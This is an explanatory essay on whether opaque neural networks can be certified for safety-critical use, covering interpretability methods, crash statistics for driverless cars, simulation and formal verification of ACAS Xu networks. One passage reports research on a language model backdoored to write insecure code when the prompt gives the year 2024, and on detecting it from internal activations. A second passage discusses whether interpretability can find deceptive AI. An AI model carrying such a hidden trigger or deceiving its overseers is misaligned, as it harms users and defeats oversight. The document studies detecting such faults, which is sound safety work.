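The closest thing to what Winfield asked for is a method that traces a single output back through a large network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed it for language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. For an 18-layer model, they trained a more readable substitute for the parts that do most of the computation on each word. In the resulting "replacement model", one feature's contribution to another is a simple product, so they could draw a graph of the steps from the prompt to the answer.

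Anthropic's post on the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, gives an example from one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, and these leading to Austin, rather than a memorised answer to the whole question. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, and that step is a reason in Winfield's sense.

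Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, reports that the largest substitute model picked the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the resulting "local" replacement model keeps the original's outputs at each layer by adding back whatever the substitute got wrong. The correction ensures that the final answer always matches, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is complete. Some of the computation may be in the correction, which nobody can interpret.

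The method also holds fixed the attention pattern, which sets how strongly each word in the prompt affects the others, so it shows what the model did with the word "Dallas" but not why that word had such a strong effect. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for short and simple prompts, they said, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result.

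Spending a few hours on each output would be far too slow for checking everything a working system does. Accident investigators have that much time, but a graph that accounts for only part of a decision might leave out the part that caused the crash.

Circuits research began with image networks, but Barez and colleagues found that most current tools were made for transformers, the design behind most language models. Large studies of features and circuits in modern convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, remain limited. The camera network, the part of a driverless car that Winfield had most reason to worry about, is therefore among the less examined.

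### Training networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to train networks with fewer connections, so that there is less to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, which left each unit with only a few connections. For each of a set of simple programming tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it good at the task. When they did the same to an ordinary "dense" network that predicted text about equally well, the part that remained was about 16 times larger.

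One task was to close quoted text in Python with the matching mark, single or double. In the small circuit that does this, one unit detects that a quotation has opened, another distinguishes single marks from double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text. The researchers found that the circuit could do the task without the rest of the network, and that performance collapsed when they deleted only the circuit.

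The 16-fold reduction applies to simple tasks that the researchers picked, and it doesn't measure how much of the whole network anyone understands. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closer to measuring that by examining weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained, which was not the case in dense networks. The zero weights need no explanation. This is still some way short of explaining the whole network, and a weight that is understood on its own may contribute to behaviour that nobody understands.

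Sparse networks are also inefficient. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They experimented with "bridges", which translate between the internal values of a sparse network and those of an existing dense one, so that the readable network might help to explain the other. But two networks can reach identical answers in different ways, so even with bridges the sparse network may not work in the same way as the dense one. The same uncertainty affects every method that studies a substitute for the original network.

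The results are mixed for Winfield's claim. Researchers can trace a decision through some networks, so opacity is not inevitable. In a large network that nobody designed to be interpretable, they can recover parts of some decisions. "More or less impossible" was a fair description in 2018 but is too strong now. Still, nobody can yet give an investigator the complete logic of a decision by a large network.

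### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation would be more useful to a certifier if it led to a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive guarantees from explanations. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then tried to prove how often each network was right.

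There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but each additional number in the list multiplies the work by 64. A list of four numbers was the longest the researchers could check this way.

They then worked out what the networks were doing. Each one gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower, and the order of the list hardly matters. If the list is 10, 12, 29 and 30, then 30 gets about 77% of the attention, 29 gets about 22% and the other two get almost none. The network then copies what it attends to, so its answer is 30.

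The researchers used this knowledge to prove that if such a network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the full lists related to them. They could then draw a conclusion about all 16.8 million lists by checking far fewer cases. Other proofs used more of the explanation and took even less work.

| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
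|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (the true average) |
| Check the simpler lists | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times less work than trying everything and loses less than five percentage points, while the shortest loses almost thirty. Shorter proofs lose more because they have to assume the worst case for anything they don't cover, and the worst cases of two parts may never occur together.

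Suppose two parts of a network each add to or subtract from the score of the right answer, and the network is correct whenever the total is above zero. On one kind of input the parts contribute +5 and −3, and on another +1 and 0. The totals are 2 and 1, so the network is always right. A proof that saves time by checking the parts separately has to combine the worst of each, +1 and −3, which gives −2, so it can't show that the network is right. An engineer who knows how the second part depends on the kind of input can avoid this problem. Gross and colleagues used a correction of this sort, and without it the 70.2% in their shortest proof fell to 34.9%.

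The same losses build up from one step of a network to the next. When the researchers approximated several parts in a row, each with a small error, the guaranteed limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network fail to add up. If so, understanding the network better would not remove the problem.

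Still, proof programs developed by closely studying one network ran on all 151, each of which had started from different random weights. A company that retrains its model every few months could in principle rerun such a program on each new version. It would need a precise specification, which pedestrian recognition lacks, and the guarantee would cover only average accuracy. A proof of 95.31% accuracy allows 4.69% of the answers to be wrong without identifying them.

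Later researchers have extended the idea, but not to a network of practical size. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the competing explanations of those networks into proofs and found that their own explanation gave better guarantees for less work. Explanations can therefore be graded by the length and strength of their proofs, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends. Until then, someone had to write the proof for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once, and tests the method on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single layer, but for the whole model the errors were so large that the proof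 guaranteed nothing. The paper describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models.

An observation about a circuit usually comes from one input, and nobody knows whether it would still hold if that input changed slightly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method that calculates limits on the attention pattern for every input within a small range. It works on ordinary pretrained transformers. Some published findings hold throughout such a range and others don't. This kind of certificate covers part of an explanation, but it doesn't show that the output is safe, which is the aim of formal verification.

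### Can interpretability support a safety claim?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the optimists. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal a wide range of faults before release, and he bet strongly that researchers would develop it within five to ten years. He worried that AI would become very powerful before the scan was ready. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei also wrote that opacity keeps AI out of some safety-critical work, because developers cannot set firm limits on what the systems will do.

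Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expected neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour to give high reliability. The tools for reading a network make errors, and a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He still thought interpretability was worth having as one of several layers of protection. The two men disagree less than the titles suggest. Amodei forecasts a useful tool, but finding "most problems" falls well short of the confidence that an aircraft certifier wants, and Nanda denies only that interpretability could be enough on its own.

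One experiment suggests that reading a model's internal values could reveal faults that testing misses. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the fault, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it. Barez and colleagues describe a follow-up in which a simple classifier read the model's internal values. Given one prompt that set off the fault and one that didn't, it identified which was which more than 99% of the time. The researchers could measure this accuracy because they had planted the fault themselves, but they couldn't do so for a fault that nobody knows about.

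The difficulty is greatest for claims that something is absent, which are the claims a safety case most needs. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a network's computation, finds no circuit for deception and reports that the network has none. The circuit may be in the other 70%. They want reports to state how much of the network was analyzed and to limit their claims to that part. If the team studied a substitute for the network, the network itself may still contain something the substitute lacks. Deleting a harmful circuit may not help, because other parts of a network sometimes take over its function.

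Such evidence is better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. If engineers find that the pedestrian detector depends on orange cloth, that is enough to stop a release, even if they understand nothing else about the network. If they find no fault of that kind, this supports the safety case a little, in proportion to how much of the network they examined. Barez and colleagues take the compatible view that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, alongside behavioural tests and, where possible, formal verification.

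### Does assurance need understanding at all?

Winfield assumed that a belief is justified only if we know how the process that produced it works. Reliabilist philosophers disagree. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if nobody knows how the process works. For example, people trust their eyesight without knowing much about the retina.

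Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). No scientist can follow every step of a large simulation, yet scientists have good reason to believe many of the results. The paper lists four sources of that confidence, none of which requires tracing how a particular output was produced: verification and validation, checks that the result holds when the assumptions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgment.

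Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They have also harmed patients with treatments that had a convincing explanation but turned out not to work. London concluded that regulators should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate at a specified task, and should not prefer a less accurate system because someone can explain it. This directly challenges Winfield's advice if the alternatives to neural networks perform worse.

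Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI in 2021. They held that a system's reliability gives a doctor grounds to believe its result, but isn't enough to decide whether to operate on a particular patient. Wood and Rebera likewise think that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgment and know enough about what the system can do. Their proposal depends on somebody having time to judge, which nobody does when an emergency brake must act within half a second.

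The main objection to reliabilism is that a record of success is evidence only about the conditions in which the system earned it. In Koopman's second example, a car trained in summer, when nobody wore a hat, encounters a person wearing one for the first time. Its record up to that day may be excellent. London's comparison with drugs is weaker here than it looks, because a drug trial can recruit people much like the future patients and human bodies change slowly, whereas streets change from month to month. The reliabilist can answer that approval should cover only conditions like those in the tests. But somebody has to decide which conditions are alike, and that is hard to judge when a change in an image too small for a person to see can make a network stop recognising a school bus.

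Understanding how the network works helps with that decision. If an engineer knows that a pedestrian detector works by finding limbs, she can expect it to cope with hats. If it works by finding orange cloth instead, she can expect it to fail on a pedestrian in grey. She could also discover that failure by testing with grey clothes, but only if she thought to do so.

But the objection also applies to explanations. Researchers check a circuit on a set of chosen inputs, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may work differently on others. An engineer who uses a circuit to predict how the network will behave in a snowstorm assumes that the network still uses that circuit in snow. An explanation therefore doesn't remove the problem of untested conditions, but she can use it to choose which conditions to test next.

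Certifiers could therefore approve some opaque systems without an explanation, if other evidence covered the conditions of use. In the braking example, a hard limit on what the network can command would do more for safety than a partial account of its circuits. Reliability figures are much less useful to an investigator after a crash. Knowing that the network is right 99.99% of the time, she still can't tell whether the fault lies in a dirty lens or in something that every car in the fleet has learned.

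## How much safety can testing alone establish?

A certifier who is willing to approve an opaque system on its test record needs to know how long that record should be. Testers can work this out without looking inside the system. They run it in the conditions it will meet in use, count the failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. This is black-box testing, and the arithmetic is the same for a neural network as for a hand-written program.

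### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing in every hour of use, and that one hour has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). Testers who want 95% confidence run the system for long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

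If testers see no failure in that time, either the failure rate is below p or they were lucky. A system with a failure rate of p or worse would run that long without failing at most one time in 20. The probability that the system is safe enough also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

Civil aviation's usual target for critical equipment is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing whether equipment meets this target would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the target is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over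 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Cars have an easier target because human drivers crash so often. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they did no worse than the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

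Any death during the test makes it longer. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives these distances for 95% confidence:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive before anyone could estimate their death rate to within 20%. That requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take about 400 years to drive.

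They then asked how long it would take to show that the cars were better than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and the cars' true rate is a fraction r of it, their method gives

n = r·(1.645)² / ((1 − r)²·H)

For cars that are 20% safer, r is 0.8 and n is about 5 billion miles. The formula uses the normal distribution, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when there are few crashes. For cars that are 80% safer, for example, the formula gives only 78 million miles, although even a perfect car would need 275 million.

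Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles of driving can provide some evidence about injury rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive far enough before release to establish safety with respect to deaths.

### Conventional software has the same problem

This arithmetic doesn't depend on machine learning, and engineers had worked through its consequences for ordinary software long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, they would expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure.

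One proposed way to shorten the wait was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. Three neural networks that process camera images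 would probably also fail together, since a pedestrian half hidden by fog is hard for all of them to detect.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

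Aviation's software guidance at the time set no numerical failure rate for software errors because no available method could give a trustworthy figure. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the good practice it called for instead fell far short of showing that the software was reliable enough. In a later newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. They denied having set a universal limit on what anyone could show, since what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available.

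So testing alone never justified trusting the software in conventional autopilots either. Certifiers also relied on how engineers had developed it and on reviewers who could read it.

### What driverless cars have recorded

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years and had been in 11 crashes. The project became Waymo, a driverless taxi company, which had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That total is growing quickly. Waymo (2026) had put it at just over 220 million at the end of March.

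Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it has enough data: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
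| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Even the low end of that wide range would mean Waymo's cars are much less dangerous than the average driver.

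Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the researchers found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The company's latest figures cover almost five times the distance and are at least as good, with 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

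The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 intersection crashes that injured someone, compared with an expected 404. They were in 88 rear-end crashes that injured someone, compared with an expected 169. They were also in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Is the comparison fair?

The human figures come from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. This weighting matters because crash risk varies within a county. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the early test areas in San Francisco had a lower crash rate than the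 county as a whole. Once the service expanded, its mix of streets was over 30% riskier than the county average.

Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction to the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

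It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare with. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re accounted for old cars by comparing Waymo with recent models over 25 million miles, and Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Nobody has a good count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so we can't yet compare Waymo's crash rate with theirs. Waymo also can't adjust the comparison for the time of day.

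Waymo has a commercial interest in the answer. Outsiders can check its crash reports against a federal database, but they depend on Waymo for its mileage, which federal rules don't require companies to report. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, want independent researchers to have access to the data. They wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough for a rigorous analysis. The record therefore supports a claim about Waymo's cars on the streets of these cities, not about driverless cars in general. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

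### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would produce about 3 deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. That distance is very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required, but they required those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for a fleet that has driven mostly on city streets, because the rate includes driving on freeways and country roads.

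To show that its cars cause deaths at less than half the national average rate, a company would need to drive them 550 million miles without a death. The large fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but only if driverless cars have roughly the same ratio of deaths to serious injuries as other cars. Their ratio might be higher if, for example, a fault that made a car fail to brake at all caused few crashes but killed someone in most of them.

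This mileage still falls far short of the aviation target. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours, less than half a percent of the 3 billion required. Waymo can show an improvement on the road after a few years because human drivers injure people so often, but an autopilot has to meet a stricter standard.

### When the record stops applying

The formula n ≈ 3/p assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but developers change the software all the time. Suppose a company replaces its driving software every three months and, like Waymo, covers about 50 million miles in that time. Human drivers would average about ten serious-injury crashes and 0.5 deaths over that distance. The company could learn whether each version causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, but it would replace the version long before learning anything useful about deaths.

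Waymo combines the miles from all its versions and argues that safety researchers do the same when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It also assesses each new version separately before release, as part of a safety case. But the combined figure is an average over past versions, and the newest could be worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Trusting the new version as much as the old one requires knowing that the change introduced no new fault, and the only way they saw to gain that confidence was to run the program for a long time.

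Even unchanged software can become more dangerous when it moves. Suppose a car has one serious crash per 100 million miles on dry roads and one per million on wet roads. In a city where 1% of the driving is in the wet, its average is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02 crashes per million miles

In a city where half the driving is on wet roads, the average is about 0.5, or 25 times higher. Tests in the first city would not reveal this unless someone separated the wet miles from the dry ones, and even then there might be too few wet miles to tell.

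Koopman made a similar point to IEEE Spectrum about Uber, which was then testing cars in Pittsburgh. He said the cars might do worse in a city that Uber had not mapped thoroughly, and that the easy fix was to operate only where it had trained them. Waymo's experience so far is encouraging. Its injury crash rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix. But none of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so these rates are not evidence of how safely its cars would drive in snow.

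Some hazards are so rare that a test may never include them. A situation that arises on average once in 100 million miles has a 61% chance of not arising in 50 million miles of testing. The test record would then be the same whether or not the car could handle the situation.

### Simulation

A computer can simulate billions of miles of driving without endangering anyone. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They thought the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct.

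Even a rare error in the simulator can undermine a safety claim based on billions of simulated miles. Suppose a car drives 10 billion simulated miles without killing anyone. If the simulator is accurate, this supports a death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, far lower than that of human drivers. But suppose the simulator gets something important wrong once in every 10 million miles, perhaps the way a cyclist swerves around a pothole. A cautious engineer would assume that the car kills someone each time, which gives 10 deaths per 100 million miles. She could not then claim that the car is as safe as a human driver, and more simulated miles wouldn't help. She would have to improve the simulator or show that the car is safe in the situations the simulator gets wrong.

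Developers can check a simulator by recreating events from real roads. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each simulation with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crash that people have, but it can't reveal a new kind that only a driverless car would cause.

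Koopman wanted companies to justify their simulations to an independent agency. If a car had driven 10 billion simulated miles without trouble, he said, the company could argue that any situation the simulation had missed would be very rare. That argument works only if the simulator produces each kind of situation about as often as real roads do.

### Accelerated testing

Another way to save time is to skip the uneventful miles. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car once every 100,000 miles. Engineers stage this 30,000 times, with dummies or in simulation, and the car never hits the child. By the same formula, they can be 95% confident that the car hits the child in fewer than one in 10,000 such encounters, which is less than once per billion miles. Ordinary driving would take 3 billion miles to show the same. But the engineers need to know how often children run into the road,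 and the staged encounters have to be as varied as real ones. The tests also don't measure the risk from hazards the engineers didn't include.

Butler and Finelli found that how much time faster tests could save for software depends on how often the system has to make a decision in use. Their target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to that target takes more than a million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second, 1.3 years for one that makes one a day, and 16 days for one that makes one a month.

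This helps with an emergency shutdown system in a nuclear power station, which rarely has to act. British guidance in the early 1990s set one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest rate anyone could assume for such a system's software, and about 30,000 successful trials are enough to support that figure. It doesn't help with flight control, or with a camera network that processes many images a second. Each test of the camera network also needs a person or another trusted system to supply the right answer.

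### Starting from earlier evidence

Bayesian methods let engineers use what they knew before the test, which the 3/p formula leaves out. They first state how probable they think each possible failure rate is, then revise those probabilities as test results come in. A car that has done well in simulation, and whose earlier versions did well on the road, would then need fewer test miles.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred this approach but showed that it achieves little for very demanding targets. Engineers can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they believed this almost as strongly before the test.

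It is also hard to describe one's beliefs about every possible failure rate, and an optimistic guess can produce unjustified confidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, considered an expert who can make only one claim, with a stated level of confidence. This became the basis of conservative Bayesian inference, which starts with the limited belief the expert can defend and otherwise makes the worst assumptions compatible with it.

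For example, suppose experts are 90% sure that a car's death rate, ε, is no more than a tenth of the human rate, p. They have no view about the other 10%. The worst assumption is that if they are wrong, the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because a test would have the most trouble exposing such a car. After n miles without a death, their confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

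0.9·e^(−εn) / (0.9·e^(−εn) + 0.1·e^(−pn))

A test that takes earlier evidence into account reaches 95% confidence after about 76 million miles, compared with 275 million for one that ignores it. But experts who are only 50% sure at the start need 300 million miles, while those who are already 95% sure need none. The reduction in miles comes almost entirely from the experts' initial belief, so a regulator would have to examine the grounds for that belief as carefully as the test results.

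A company could use its earlier releases as evidence for the next one only if it knew that they had succeeded. Success here means a death rate below a tenth of the human rate, and no release stays on the road long enough for anyone to find out whether it met that standard. If the company did know, it could apply a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successful releases would justify 90% confidence in the ninth.

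When engineers can read a design, as with the braking rule, they can base their initial belief on it. For an opaque network, they would need other evidence about how it behaves on untested inputs.

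## Can the behaviour of a neural network be proved?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In formal verification, engineers specify a range of inputs and a property that the output must have, and a program called a solver tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. If the property is false, the solver should find a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. Sometimes the solver runs out of time and returns neither a proof nor a counterexample.

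*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer. The solver needs access to the network's weights, but nobody has to understand them. Gross and colleagues used proofs to guarantee how often a tiny network was right on average. Formal verification usually requires a property to hold for every input, so a single bad input refutes it.

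### A proof about two units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two units and adds their outputs:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose y must stay below 1.5. An engineer who tries x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.8 gets y = 0.5. Any further tests would also give acceptable values, but she can't try every input.

The simplest kind of proof works through the network, calculating the range of values each unit can output. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to show that y stays below 1.5. It allows for both units reaching 1 together, which can't happen, because x₁ would have to be larger than x₂ for one unit and smaller for the other.

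The solver can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit's output is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit's output is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of the two cases, so the solver has proved that y never exceeds 1. If the engineers had asked for y to stay below 0.9, the solver would have returned the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

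A better way of calculating bounds avoids the split. For z between −1 and 1, the bent graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Putting that line in place of each unit gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out because the lines preserve the fact that both units depend on the same difference. Many modern solvers pass lines like these through a network layer by layer. The result is rarely this exact, because the lines usually leave some slack, which builds up over the layers until the solver has to split the problem into cases after all.

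### Why the work can explode

Each unit is either on, passing its sum forward, or off, with an output of zero. Once the solver has fixed which units are on, the network becomes a plain weighted sum, and linear programming, a standard method, can check the property quickly. The number of on–off patterns doubles with each added unit, from four for two units to 2³⁰⁰ for 300 units, which is roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

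Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means that if a counterexample exists, someone who is told the right on–off pattern can confirm it quickly. It also means that a method that was fast on every network could be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, such as finding out whether a complicated logical formula can be true. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

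The small network shows how to turn a logical formula into a network. Here 1 means true and 0 means false. The unit max(0, x₂ − x₁) is 1 if the clause "x₁ or not x₂" is false and 0 if it is true. The other unit does the same for "x₂ or not x₁". So y can be 0 only if both clauses can be true together. A longer formula needs one unit for each clause. It also needs a way to exclude inputs such as 0.5, for example the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1), which for x from 0 to 1 is zero only at 0 and 1. Deciding whether a formula with three terms in each clause can be true is a standard hard problem, and a fast solver for all networks would solve it quickly too.

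Verification is therefore intractable in the sense of needing too much computation, but only in the worst case. Most current solvers cope by a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole input range. If they are tight enough, the proof is finished.
2. If not, search for a counterexample by adjusting an input step by step in the direction that makes the output worse.
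3. If that fails too, choose a unit that might be on or off and treat the two cases separately. (Some solvers cut the input range in half instead.)
4. Repeat for each case until the solver has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

Each split narrows the possible values of other units. Many of these units are then always on or always off, so they need no splits of their own. The solver may therefore finish after checking a tiny fraction of the patterns, although nobody can be sure of this in advance.

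### Networks that advise aircraft

The best-known test of these methods is a collision-avoidance system for drones called ACAS Xu. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which engineers are developing to succeed the system that large airliners carry today. ACAS Xu takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

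The developers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worry because computers certified for aircraft have little memory. They then trained neural networks to imitate the table. Katz and colleagues worked on a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft would be at the same height. Each network has 300 units in six layers, and together the 45 need less than 3 megabytes.

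Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already applied formal proof to a table in 2015. They studied the version of ACAS X for airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend. They used a theorem prover to work out the positions and speeds at which each advisory is safe, given certain assumptions about how the aircraft move. They then compared these with the real table and found some advice that conflicted with their theorem. This approach suits a table because a program can check an entry against the theorem. A network has no entries, and its advice could change anywhere between two checked inputs.

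Katz and colleagues considered the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work insufficient for a neural network. They wrote Reluplex, a solver that extends linear programming. It starts with values that may break the rules of some units and repairs them one at a time, splitting a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs fail to settle it. They used it to check ten requirements, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

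| Requirement | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are best) | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
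| Six requirements, each for a single network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The proofs in the first row took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. That is a lot of computing for such small networks, but a tiny fraction of what checking all 2³⁰⁰ patterns would take. Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about a tenth of the units before the bounds determined the rest.
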